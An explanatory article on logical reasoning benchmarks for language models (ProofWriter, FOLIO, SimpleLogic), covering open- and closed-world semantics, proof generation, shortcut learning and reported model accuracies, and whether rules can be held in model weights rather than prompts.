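# Reasoning over explicit rules and facts in language models: ProofWriter, FOLIO and rules held in the weights

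## Rules, facts and the places a language model can hold them

Reasoning over explicit rules and facts is a task for language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model receives a short set of English sentences, some stating facts about named individuals and others stating general rules, followed by one more statement. It has to decide whether that statement is true, false or undecided, using only the sentences supplied. If the text contains "Kind people are young", the model must accept that rule within the problem, even though it isn't true in general.

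In 1959 John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would accept general knowledge and draw conclusions from it. Such programs needed their knowledge in a formal language, and writing it that way turned out to be a major obstacle. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, instead put the facts and rules into English sentences and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to give the same answers as a formal reasoner. Their dataset, RuleTaker, has two well-known successors. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, generated similar problems by machine and attached proofs to the provable answers. Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022), in *FOLIO*, had people write the stories and translate every sentence into first-order logic, a formal language with predicates, connectives such as "and"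 and "not", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists".

In all three datasets, the rules are part of the model's input text. A chess player, by contrast, remembers the rules and doesn't reread them before each move. Whether a language model can also reason about new facts using rules it holds in memory is a harder question, and stating it properly requires some terms from logic and machine learning.

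### A theory about Charlie, Erin and Dave

The opening illustration of the ProofWriter paper has four facts and four rules:

- Erin is young.
- Charlie is big.
- Dave is white.
- Charlie is blue.
- If someone is young and not kind then they are big.
- If someone is blue then they are kind.
- Kind people are young.
- If someone is big and young then they are quiet.

A fact is a statement about a named thing, assumed to be true in the problem. A rule is a general if-then statement. "Kind people are young" is a rule because it means "if someone is kind then they are young". The facts and rules of one problem form its theory, or knowledge set, and several questions may share a theory.

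Is Charlie quiet? None of the eight sentences settles it alone, but three steps do:

1. Charlie is blue, and blue people are kind, so Charlie is kind.
2. Kind people are young, so Charlie is young.
3. Charlie is big (given) and young (from step 2), and big young people are quiet, so Charlie is quiet.

Those steps form a proof, which Tafjord and colleagues represent as a graph in which facts and rules alternate. An arrow from a fact to a rule means that the fact helps meet the rule's condition, and an arrow from a rule to a fact means that the fact follows. "Charlie is blue" and "Charlie is big" are at the ends of this graph, while "Charlie is kind" and "Charlie is young" are intermediate conclusions.

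The depth of an answer, or its number of hops, is the number of rule applications in the shortest proof. "Charlie is quiet" has depth three, and "Charlie is blue" has depth zero because looking it up is enough. For proofs that branch, Clark and colleagues use the depth of the shallowest proof tree, counted along its longest branch. If the theory did not contain "Charlie is big" and one extra rule had to supply it from some other fact, the proof would use four rule applications but still have depth three.

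The proof does not use three of the eight sentences: "Erin is young", "Dave is white", and the rule about people who are young and not kind. Facts and rules that a question does not need are called distractors. Chen, Weiss and colleagues (2023) point out in *RECKONING* that a distractor for one question may be essential to another. The rule about young people who are not kind is one example, as we will see with a question about Erin.

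### What to do when no proof exists

Nothing in the theory connects Dave, who is white, to being quiet. Two standard conventions cover such cases. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever one cannot prove counts as false. People read railway timetables this way, assuming there is no noon train if none is listed. Under the open-world assumption, a statement that one can neither prove nor disprove is unknown. So "Dave is quiet" is False in a closed world and Unknown in an open one.

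Erin is young. If she is also not kind, then she is big, and if she is big and young, then she is quiet. The only rule that could make her kind requires her to be blue, and nothing makes her blue, so "Erin is kind" cannot be proved. In a closed world, this failure is enough to establish that she is not kind, a principle logicians call negation as failure. The other two rules then apply, and "Erin is quiet" is True. In an open world, the same failure leaves it undecided whether she is kind. The rule about people who are not kind therefore cannot apply, nothing else makes her big, and "Erin is quiet" is Unknown.

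So the choice of convention can turn an Unknown into a True as well as into a False. It also changes how answers respond to new information. Adding "Erin is blue" to the theory makes her kind, so the closed-world argument that she is big fails, and "Erin is quiet" changes from True to False. In an open world, additions can settle an Unknown, but they never change a True or a False as long as the theory stays consistent.

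Negation as failure can also leave a theory with no consistent assignment of truth values. This happens if we add the rule "Big people are kind" to the original theory, because then if Erin is not kind she is big, and if she is big she is kind. Clark and colleagues discard such theories and keep those that are "stratified", where a reasoner can finish working out who is kind before applying any rule that depends on someone not being kind.

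A closed world doesn't need statements that something is false, so the closed-world version of ProofWriter bans negative facts and negative conclusions, though it still allows "not" in a rule's condition. The open-world version must allow negative facts and conclusions, because without them the answer for a positive statement could never be False. The eight sentences can't prove that anyone is not quiet. If we add the rule "White people are not quiet", then "Dave is white" gives "Dave is not quiet" in one step, and the answer for "Dave is quiet" changes from Unknown to False. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (Richardson and Sabharwal, 2021) gives a two-step example in which Bob is round, round people are big, and big people are not green, so "Bob is green" is False.

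### The three labels, formally

Write S for the theory and H for the statement in question. S entails H, in symbols S ⊨ H, if H is true in every situation in which all of S is true. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, define the open-world labels accordingly:

- True: S ⊨ H
- False: S ⊨ ¬H (the theory entails "not H")
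- Unknown: S ⊭ H and S ⊭ ¬H

The definition assumes that S is consistent, because a contradictory theory entails everything and would make H both True and False. If S is consistent, replacing H with "not H" swaps True and False and leaves Unknown unchanged. A system that labels both "Dave is quiet" and "Dave is not quiet" True has therefore made a mistake, whichever consistent theory it was given.

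ProofWriter uses a narrower notion than entailment, in which a fact is true if it is in the theory or is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are true. A program can find all such facts by forward chaining, which means applying every rule whose conditions hold, adding the conclusions to the theory, and repeating until nothing new appears. *TANSAR* (2026) describes the resulting open-world procedure, which answers True if the chaining derives H, False if it derives "not H", and Unknown if it derives neither.

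Forward chaining applies rules only from conditions to conclusion, a restriction that first-order logic does not have. The difference matters when the added rule is "White people are not quiet" and the question is whether Charlie is white. The three-step proof established that Charlie is quiet. If he were white he would not be quiet, so in first-order logic "Charlie is white" is False. But no rule has "not white" as its conclusion, so forward chaining never derives it, and the answer under ProofWriter's semantics is Unknown. FOLIO, whose labels rest on first-order logic, would count the statement as False, so the three labels the datasets share do not mean quite the same thing in both.

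Deciding entailment in the full sense requires a different tool. For FOLIO, *TANSAR* uses a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false can make a set of formulas true together. The formulas first have to refer to particular individuals, so each general rule becomes one copy per named individual and one for an anonymous individual. For Charlie, Erin and Dave, the four original rules would become sixteen. To test whether S entails H, one adds "not H" to S. If the solver finds that no assignment makes all the formulas true, H follows.

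### Prompt, weights and cache

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. Most of the computation is multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices, whose entries are the model's weights. The prompt is the text a user gives the model. A new prompt changes what the model computes but not its weights.

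Training changes the weights. It needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts some text. For tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T and weights θ the usual loss is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which a change of the weights raises the loss fastest. A gradient step moves the weights a little the other way:

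θ ← θ − α∇L(θ),

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. Pretraining consists of a vast number of these steps on a large body of text. Fine-tuning means continuing from the pretrained weights with further steps on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. A few gradient steps on "Kind people are young" will make "young" more probable after "Kind people are". Whether they also lead the model to conclude that Charlie, who is kind, is young is a separate matter, which only experiments can settle.

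Full fine-tuning updates every weight and produces a full new copy of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced an adapter that needs less training and storage. It freezes each original matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, for some small number r. With d and k both 1,000 and r equal to 4, LoRA trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially gives the same outputs as the original. Users can add BA into W₀ and later subtract it, which makes adapters easy to swap. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the storage for each task from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes.

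An adapter can come from gradient training or from a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs weights for another network. A hypernetwork can turn a document into an adapter in a single pass. The survey *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats gradient training and hypernetworks as two ways of acquiring the same kind of object. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) also lists both methods for adapters that each hold one document.

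A transformer stores the text in a prompt as vectors. As it processes a token, every attention layer computes two vectors for that token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, the layer compares it with the stored keys to determine which earlier tokens matter, and mixes their values into the computation. The key-value cache keeps these vectors so that the model need not recompute them. Once the model has processed the eight sentences about Charlie, Erin and Dave, it can answer several questions from the same cache. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, call this form of storage activation memory and contrast it with parametric memory, which training creates by changing the weights.

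Papers define parametric memory differently, which can mislead readers. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classifies key-value caches as "parametric memory" because they are internal to the model. The survey of in-parameter memory excludes ordinary caches because they are a by-product of processing text. The narrower usage is more helpful for rules. Under that usage, in-context reasoning means answering with the facts and rules in the prompt, cached or not, while a parametric rule is one the model can use because training stored it in the weights, with no copy in the prompt.

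Anyone can inspect a rule in a prompt and change it by editing a sentence, but the rule takes up room in a limited context window, and the computation grows with the length of the text. A rule in the weights takes no room in the prompt and lasts beyond the session, but it is harder to inspect, correct or delete, as Han, Yu and colleagues note of weight-based memory in general.

### Three things that "learning rules" can mean

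The phrase "the model learned the rules" can refer to at least three different achievements, and papers do not always specify which.

(a) The model may have learned the inference procedure, the general skill of applying whatever rules it is given. RuleTaker trains this skill. Its rules differ from theory to theory, so "Kind people are young" may hold in one problem and be absent from the next, and remembering it would not help and could cause errors. Clark and colleagues describe the aim as learning to emulate a reasoning algorithm, which they distinguish from inducing rules from examples, such as working out from family histories that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Once trained, the model needs only a new prompt to handle a new theory.

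(b) The model may have memorised one problem's theory. All eight sentences go into the weights, and the prompt contains only the question "Is Charlie quiet?". RECKONING works this way, taking a few gradient steps on each theory before answering questions about it. Of the three senses, only this one requires per-sample retraining, since the next problem has different people and rules. Several questions about one theory can share the same update. A hypernetwork can avoid the gradient steps by producing the new weights in one pass, but it has to be trained first.

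(c) The model may have memorised a fixed set of rules and be able to apply them to new facts. For example, if the weights hold the four rules about kind, young, big and quiet people, the prompt can be "Fred is big. Fred is blue. Is Fred quiet?" The answer is True, by the same three steps as for Charlie, but two of those steps go through "kind" and "young", which are not in the prompt. The model needs retraining only if the rules change, not for each new person.

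Much practical knowledge fits (c). A tax code, for example, stays the same for a year while the taxpayers vary. ProofWriter's electricity problems have a similar structure on a small scale. Each dataset has a fixed set of five to twelve general rules about circuits, and each example adds two to five facts about a particular circuit and a question, such as whether the light bulb is glowing. ProofWriter includes the rules in every prompt. Moving them into the weights and leaving only the facts in the prompt would turn the exercise into (c). According to Niu and colleagues, researchers commonly expect this division, with reusable rules in the weights and specific facts in the cache.

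That expectation is a hypothesis, and (c) requires more than storage. A model that can recite all four rules must still recall the right one at each step, with no text to consult, and chain the results, so it also needs something like the skill in (a). Negative and undecided answers are harder still. To conclude that Erin is not kind in a closed world, or that the matter is unknown in an open one, the model must establish that no other rule would make her kind. It can check this against eight sentences when the theory is in the prompt, but rules held in the weights are mixed with everything else the model has learned about kindness, with nothing to mark which ones belong to the theory.

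## ProofWriter: machine-generated rules with complete proofs

A program can write thousands of theories like the one about Charlie, Erin and Dave, each with its own rules, and compute the right answers. Clark and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI built such a generator for RuleTaker, and Tafjord and colleagues adapted it for ProofWriter. The meaning of a ProofWriter score depends largely on how the generator works.

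### From random logic to English

The generator writes each example in logic, then converts it to English. It draws 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules at random. Half of the examples are about people, with four names from a pool of ten and seven attributes from a pool of fourteen. The other half are about animals and can also include relations between them, such as "The rabbit chases the bald eagle". Half of each kind contain negation.

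A reasoner then runs forward chaining on the theory and records the proofs. At each depth, the generator turns one proved fact into a True question and negates a proved fact to make a False one. It makes the same number of questions from facts that the theory does not prove. These are False in a closed world, and the generator inserts "not" into half of them to make them True. As a result, the presence of "not" in a question does not help predict the closed-world answer. Finally, templates turn the logic into sentences such as "All rough people are green".

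ProofWriter has five main sets, D0, D1, D2, D3 and D5, named after their maximum question depth. Each has about 100,000 questions. The closed-world D5 has 4,935 theories, with about twenty questions per theory. D5 theories have 9.8 implications on average, and the dataset lists every possible proof of each, with more than 3,000 proofs for some questions.

Tafjord and colleagues regenerated the closed-world theories because some of Clark's contained negated facts or were not stratified, which a faulty check had missed. For the open-world version, they recomputed the answers, which are split roughly equally among True, False and Unknown.

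Two smaller collections test whether a model can handle text that wasn't generated from templates. ParaRules has 40,000 questions on about 2,000 theories. Crowdworkers reworded its facts and rules, so that "Bob is cold" became "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold". Birds-Electricity has 5,270 questions on six small hand-written rulebases and is used only for testing.

### Writing a proof as a string

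Clark and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer that classifies text, to answer true-or-false questions. It answered 99% of questions correctly on theories that were not in its training data, but it gave no reasons for its answers.

*PRover* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) added proofs by classification. Its model predicts whether each fact, each rule and each possible arrow between them belongs in the proof. An optimisation program then picks the most probable set of arrows that forms a connected graph. The resulting proof omits intermediate conclusions, such as "Charlie is kind".

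The ProofWriter model generates proofs as text instead. Tafjord and colleagues fine-tuned T5-11B, a transformer with 11 billion weights that turns one piece of text into another. Every sentence of the theory gets a label, and the proof that Charlie is quiet becomes:

`# rule18%conc1 & fact5 # rule12%conc2 # rule11%conc3 fact16`

Each "#" joins a conclusion to its support, "%" links a conclusion to the rule that produces it, and "&" combines two conditions. Because "#" and "&" come before the two items they join, the string needs no brackets. In this string, conclusion 1 follows from fact 5 and conclusion 2 by rule 18; conclusion 2 follows from conclusion 3 by rule 12; and conclusion 3 follows from fact 16 by rule 11. The final part gives the conclusions in English.

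There are two ways to produce such a proof. The all-at-once model reads the theory and the question, then writes the answer and the whole proof together. The iterative model reads only the theory and writes one new fact that follows by a single rule, with its one-step proof. Given the theory about Charlie, it might write "Charlie is kind". The system adds this sentence to the theory and runs the model again. The model can now derive "Charlie is young", and the process repeats until it outputs "None". The system then looks for the question, or its negation, among the facts. Tafjord and colleagues trained the iterative model by splitting each theory into steps, so a theory with three implications gives four examples, the last with "None" as its target.

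In the all-at-once format, the model generates the answer before the proof, so the proof cannot have influenced the answer and may be a plausible justification added afterwards. The iterative system has no separate answer. It counts "Charlie is quiet" as true only because the model derived it, and each earlier conclusion in the proof was part of the model's input when it took the next step. Tafjord and colleagues call such proofs faithful for this reason. The proof shows the sequence of steps, but not how the network picks a rule and matches it to a fact within each step.

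The iterative method derives everything it can before processing the question, and the growing theory can exceed T5's input limit of 512 tokens.

### The 2020 results

ProofWriter produced correct proofs more often than PRover. On the original D5 test set, both systems answered about 99% of questions correctly, but the all-at-once ProofWriter got 96.2% of proofs right, against 87.1% for PRover. At depth 5, the proof scores were 86.4% and 65.1%. A proof counted as correct only if its graph exactly matched one of the reference proofs, so one wrong edge made the whole proof incorrect.

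Both ProofWriter methods did about equally well at depths they had seen in training. To test them on longer proofs, Tafjord and colleagues trained them on theories with questions up to depth 3 and tested them on D5. These are the open-world results, in per cent:

| Question depth | All-at-once: answer | All-at-once: proof | Iterative: answer | Iterative: proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8 | 94.5 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
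| 4 | 99.3 | 71.4 | 99.1 | 96.5 |
| 5 | 93.7 | 35.1 | 98.8 | 86.4 |

At depth 5, the all-at-once model gave the right answer 93.7% of the time but a correct proof only 35.1% of the time. A smaller version, with 770 million weights, got more answers right (98.9%) but fewer proofs (24.4%). So a model can label deep questions almost perfectly and still fail to produce correct proofs for most of them. Tafjord and colleagues also checked the proofs by giving the model each step as a separate question. Only 16.4% of the depth-5 proofs were both correct and confirmed by this check.

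Without training on the Birds-Electricity rulebases, the iterative model scored 97.0% on their proofs, the all-at-once model 84.5% and PRover 80.5%. On ParaRules, the all-at-once model scored 98.5% and PRover 95.1%, but both had trained on other paraphrased examples. Without such training, Clark's best model had scored 66.6% on ParaRules answers overall and 25.4% at depth 4, so its accuracy depended heavily on the templates.

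Tafjord and colleagues also tested enumeration, in which the model lists everything that follows from a theory. The iterative model produced exactly the right set for 94.8% of open-world D5 theories, compared with 48.9% for the all-at-once model. In a second task, abduction, the model must name every fact that would, on its own, make an unprovable statement provable. It found the complete set in 93.5% of the D5 cases. They suggest using abduction on models that combine stated rules with knowledge from pretraining, to make the unstated fact explicit.

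### Open-world scores since then

More recent work often puts the theory in a general-purpose model's prompt without training the model on ProofWriter. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Working Memory Enhances Language Models for Complex Rule Application*, tested GPT-4 on 300 open-world questions of depth 3 to 5. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning and got 61.3% right. The researchers also point out that the commonly used "depth-5" subset mixes depths 0 to 5, which makes it easier than a set of only depth-5 questions.

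Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, tested five open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on open-world questions of depth 3. When told to reason step by step, the models scored from 37.1% (Llama-3.2-3B) to 75.0% (Gemma-2-9B). Guessing gives about 33%. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised Phi-3-mini's score from 51.1% to 73.9%. This large gain suggests that many of its errors came from misunderstanding the task, perhaps when to answer Unknown, rather than from an inability to chain rules. But the same examples lowered Gemma's score by three points. The paper's method, which shifts a model's internal activations along directions shared by English and symbolic proofs, added between 1.6 and 5.0 points.

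In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained a still smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on artificial proofs. It had to choose the next step without writing out any reasoning, and the problems gradually required it to search further ahead. The model reached 54.9%, compared with 40.6% when it trained on the full range of difficulty from the start with equal computation. The result needs some caution because it comes from one training run, and earlier checkpoints of the curriculum model scored between 33.6% and 41.1%.

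These results come from small or old models, so they tell us little about the best current ones. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) gives a better idea, because it measures two-way accuracy on much deeper deductions than ProofWriter's, which stop at depth 5. GPT-5.5 stayed highly accurate up to depth 16 and Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well up to depth 12, while the accuracy of most other models fell sharply after depth 10.

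### Narrow language and surface cues

ProofWriter's templated English has a vocabulary of 101 words and 48 sentence structures. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) computed which steps occur in every possible proof of an answer. At depth 5, 94% of the steps in ProofWriter's smallest proofs were unavoidable in this sense, so the depth labels are accurate. In another dataset, FLD×2, problems labeled "depth 5" had only about two unavoidable steps. However, 85–90% of the facts in ProofWriter theories are never used. The logic is also narrow, as the depth-5 questions need only 42 different combinations of rule types.

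The rule language allows much harder problems. Richardson and Sabharwal show that its open-world version can express any 3SAT formula, a standard form for hard satisfiability problems, and they construct difficult theories from such formulas. The kind of random sampling used to generate ProofWriter isn't designed to produce such theories.

A more serious worry is that a model may get the answer without using the logic. Juran and colleagues note that ProofWriter's labels follow a surface cue. At least one cue comes from how the dataset was built. Half of the examples have no negation in their theories, so in an open world "Dave is quiet" can only be True or Unknown, and "Dave is not quiet" can only be False or Unknown. The generator had made the word "not" useless as a clue in the closed-world version, but in these examples it rules out one of the three answers, and even a model that sees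 only the question can exploit this.

Clark and colleagues had tested whether the model relied on the wrong sentences by deleting sentences one at a time. If the proof depends on the deleted sentence, the answer should change from True to False. The model's answer changed in 81% of about 20,500 such cases and stayed True in the rest.

### SimpleLogic

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, asked whether near-perfect accuracy shows that a model has learned to reason. They built SimpleLogic, a class of logic problems that use almost no natural language. Each problem concerns one person, Alice, and uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150. The model must decide whether a given adjective can be proved true of Alice. Rules have one to three conditions and no negation, and answers need 0 to 6 steps.

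Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT, an earlier transformer similar to RoBERTa, is large enough for this kind of reasoning. They set the weights by hand so that the first layer parses the text and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. This 12-layer model solves every problem up to depth 10. The proof does not show whether training would find such weights.

They sampled problems in two ways. Rule-Priority draws facts and rules at random and then computes which adjectives are provable. Label-Priority first decides at random which adjectives are to be provable and then draws facts and rules that agree. Both methods can produce any problem in the space, and the correct procedure is the same for both. Each yielded 560,000 examples. These are BERT's accuracies in per cent:

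| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.4 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-Priority with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 80.3 | 55.2 |

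A model that had learned forward chaining would score about the same in every row. BERT failed whenever the sampling method changed, even after training on data from both methods.

Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to statistical features, which are properties of a problem that correlate with its answer. The simplest is the number of rules. Without negation, an extra rule can make more things provable but never fewer, so the probability that the answer is True tends to rise with the number of rules. Among Rule-Priority problems, 49.9% of those with 38 rules were True, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A model can use this correlation without tracing any proofs. The correlation comes from logic itself rather than a mistake in the dataset, but its exact shape differs between sampling methods, so a model that relies on it fails when the method changes.

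To test this, they balanced True and False answers for every rule count up to 80. Training on the balanced data raised depth-6 accuracy on Label-Priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. But removing all such features is impractical. Balancing just one combination of values would require sampling at least 5.5 times as much data for the number of facts alone, 20 times as much after adding the average rule length, and 55.6 times as much after adding the number of rules.

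This study calls scores like ProofWriter's 99% into question, because ProofWriter's training and test theories come from the same generator. The iterative model is less open to this criticism than the classifiers, because it must name a particular new fact and the rule behind it, which it can't work out from the number of rules. It also scored 97% on hand-written rulebases, which did not come from the generator.

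Later studies have found similar shortcuts. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025), a small transformer that had to answer with a single token memorised its training examples and did no better than chance on new ones. It succeeded only on a version of the data where false examples contained an extra element, and it did so by detecting that element. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) extends SimpleLogic to chains of 11 steps and favours BERT-type models over the decoder-only type behind most chatbots.

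Juran and colleagues found that training on problems with many unavoidable steps made no difference in telling true from false once they balanced negation. These problems had at first seemed to be better training data, but negation gave away more of their labels.

The evidence is mixed for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) asked such models whether sets of two-part conditions could all be true together. On contradictory sets, Qwen3-Next fell from 100% correct with 5 conditions to 76.7% with 100. Longer problems are harder even for a sound method, so that drop alone doesn't show that the model used a shortcut. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they changed a problem's structure but kept its surface statistics fixed, which is stronger evidence of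 a shortcut. Juran and colleagues built problems in which every planned step is unavoidable, some with more than 13 steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved every problem whose answer was true or false, while gpt-oss-120b, at low reasoning effort, fell from 89% on the shortest problems to 10% on the longest. BERT's failure in 2022 therefore doesn't reflect a limit on language models in general, but a high score still needs support from a test on a different distribution.

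### Why memorised rules cannot help

One explanation for a high ProofWriter score can be excluded without any experiment: that the model remembers rules from its training problems.

Clark and colleagues made sure that no theory appears in both training and test data. Individual rules do recur. Fourteen attributes allow only 14 × 13 = 182 rules of the simple form "Kind people are young", and the generator draws on them for thousands of theories. A model could easily memorise them. But the correct label depends only on the theory T in the prompt and the question q:

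label = f(T, q),

where f is the same forward-chaining procedure for every problem. Rules from earlier problems do not enter into it.

Suppose a model has memorised the rule "Kind people are young" and is then asked whether Fiona is young, given a new theory in which she is kind.

- If the new theory contains the rule, the answer is True, and the model can read the rule in the prompt.
- If it doesn't, and nothing else bears on her being young, the open-world answer is Unknown. A model that applies the memorised rule answers True and is wrong.
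- If it contains "Kind people are not young", the answer is False, and the memorised rule contradicts it.

The generator picks attributes at random for each theory, so rules from training are no more likely than others to hold in the next one. Remembering them therefore doesn't help a model, even when it misses a rule in the prompt. Training also discourages the model from using remembered rules, because the loss rises whenever it applies a rule that the current theory lacks.

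So a model can carry the inference procedure f over from training to test problems, but not memorised rules. It can also carry over knowledge of English. When Clark and colleagues replaced every word with a random one, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 83.3%, although the logic was unchanged. Statistical features of the generator carry over too, so a high score doesn't prove that the model has learned f.

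The same design prevents ProofWriter from testing whether a model can reason with rules held in its weights. Even the electricity problems, which use fixed rules, don't test this, because every prompt includes the rules and Tafjord and colleagues trained no model on them.

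## FOLIO: stories written by people and checked in first-order logic

Computer science students and researchers, all with some training in first-order logic, wrote FOLIO's premises as 487 short stories about things that are true or plausible in the real world. ProofWriter, by contrast, generates its rules at random and uses templates to put them into English. For each FOLIO story, the writers added about three conclusions, which a model has to label True, False or Unknown. They also translated every sentence into a logical formula so that a program could check the labels. The work took 980 hours.

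Schoelkopf and colleagues report 1,430 conclusions, divided into 1,001 for training, 203 for validation and 226 for testing, but their tables give a total of 1,435. All the conclusions about one story are in the same split, so a test story is always new to the model.

### Random Wikipedia pages and chained syllogisms

The 304 WikiLogic stories began with Wikipedia's random-page link. Writers clicked it repeatedly to find topics, then invented premises and conclusions without a template.

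Writing complicated logic from scratch is slow, so for the other 183 stories, called HybLogic, Schoelkopf and colleagues first generated logical skeletons. Each skeleton is a chain of syllogisms in which the conclusion of one becomes a premise of the next. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, such as "All M are P, all S are M, so all S are P". Only 24 of the 256 possible forms are valid. Writers then replaced the letters with phrases from everyday life.

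In one of these stories, employees who are good at time management deal efficiently with their daily work, those who are efficient perform better than others, and those who perform better have more opportunities for promotion. James does not have more opportunities. It follows that he doesn't perform better than others, isn't efficient and isn't good at time management. So "James exercises every week and is good at time management" is False, though GPT-4 answered Unknown. The argument depends on James being an employee, which none of the premises states.

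Reviewers then found factual errors or biased content in 39.2% of the stories and rewrote those. They reserved "either … or" for cases where exactly one option holds, and they added commonsense premises that an argument needed but left unstated, such as that a town in a region is also in the region's country. Finally, a small inference engine from a Stanford course computed a label for each conclusion from the formulas.

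### Three questions about wild turkeys

The FOLIO paper illustrates the task with a WikiLogic story about a turkey named Tom. It has six premises, although the caption counts five. The first lists six types of wild turkey: Eastern, Osceola, Gould's, Merriam's, Rio Grande and Ocellated. With the names shortened, its formula is

∀x (WildTurkey(x) → Eastern(x) ∨ Osceola(x) ∨ Goulds(x) ∨ Merriams(x) ∨ RioGrande(x) ∨ Ocellated(x)),

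where ∨ means "or". The next four premises state that Tom is not Eastern, not Osceola, not Gould's, and neither Merriam's nor Rio Grande. The last states that Tom is a wild turkey. There are three conclusions to label:

- "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is True. Tom is a wild turkey, so he belongs to at least one of the six types, and the premises rule out five.
- "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is False. The second premise is its negation, so this label needs no other premise.
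- "Joey is a wild turkey" is Unknown, because no premise mentions Joey.

ProofWriter's forward chaining adds one definite fact at a time, so it couldn't reach the first answer. Applying the turkey rule to Tom gives only six alternatives joined by "or", and five must be ruled out to leave a definite fact.

A model may also bring outside knowledge to this story, which makes FOLIO a less pure test of in-context reasoning than ProofWriter, whose rules are random. A true premise about turkeys may match something the model learned from Wikipedia. That knowledge can help a model that misreads a premise, but it can also lead the model to a wrong answer when the text leaves a matter open. Schoelkopf and colleagues attribute about 5% of GPT-4's wrong answers to commonsense shortcuts of this kind. Like ProofWriter, FOLIO puts every premise in the prompt, so it doesn't test rules held only in the weights.

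### More words, slightly more logic

Schoelkopf and colleagues compare the two datasets as follows:

| | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500,000 | 1,435 |
| Vocabulary (words) | 101 | 4,351 |
| Distinct sentence structures | 48 | 76 |
| Reasoning depth | 0–5 | 0–7 |

FOLIO has 43 times the vocabulary but only about 1.6 times as many logical sentence structures, so most of the added variety is in the language. Two sentences share a structure if their formulas have the same shape.

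The most common depth is four, and 28.7% of the conclusions have a depth of five or more. ProofWriter's depths count rule applications, but the FOLIO paper also describes its depth distribution by the number of premises a conclusion needs, so the two may not be quite comparable. Most WikiLogic conclusions need one to five premises, and most HybLogic conclusions need five to eight.

FOLIO is small because people wrote its stories. It has about a thousand training examples, and its public validation set has so few questions that each one changes accuracy by half a percentage point.

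### Scores from GPT-4 to GPT-5

In the original experiments, always answering True would have scored 38.5%. After fine-tuning on FOLIO, RoBERTa scored 62.1% and Flan-T5-Large, a model with 783 million weights, scored 65.9%. GPT-4, the best general-purpose model tested, scored 64.2% with eight worked examples in its prompt.

GPT-4 scored much higher on the WikiLogic stories (75.4%) than on the HybLogic stories (53.1%). Schoelkopf and colleagues call the lower figure slightly better than random, though random guessing gives 33.3%. They suggest that the hybrid stories are logically harder, and that GPT-4 may have seen texts like the WikiLogic stories in training. The scores can't separate these explanations, because HybLogic conclusions also need more premises. The fine-tuned RoBERTa did slightly better on HybLogic (63.5%) than on WikiLogic (60.7%), probably because it had learned some of the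 recurring skeletons.

More recent studies use the validation set because the test set isn't public. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (Ni, Xiao and Liang, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash first on reasoning step by step in English, then on translating the problem into code for a logic solver, which computed the answer. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 write their translations and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

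| Who or what answered | Questions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Students without logic training | Test | 61.8 |
| GPT-4, eight examples | Test | 64.2 |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | Test | 68.9 |
| GPT-4 with a logic solver, best result | Test | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | Validation, repaired | 73.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a logic solver | Validation, repaired | 86.7 |
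| GPT-5, Lean proofs | Validation | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Lean proofs | Validation | 86.6 |
| Students who know first-order logic | Test | 96.0 |

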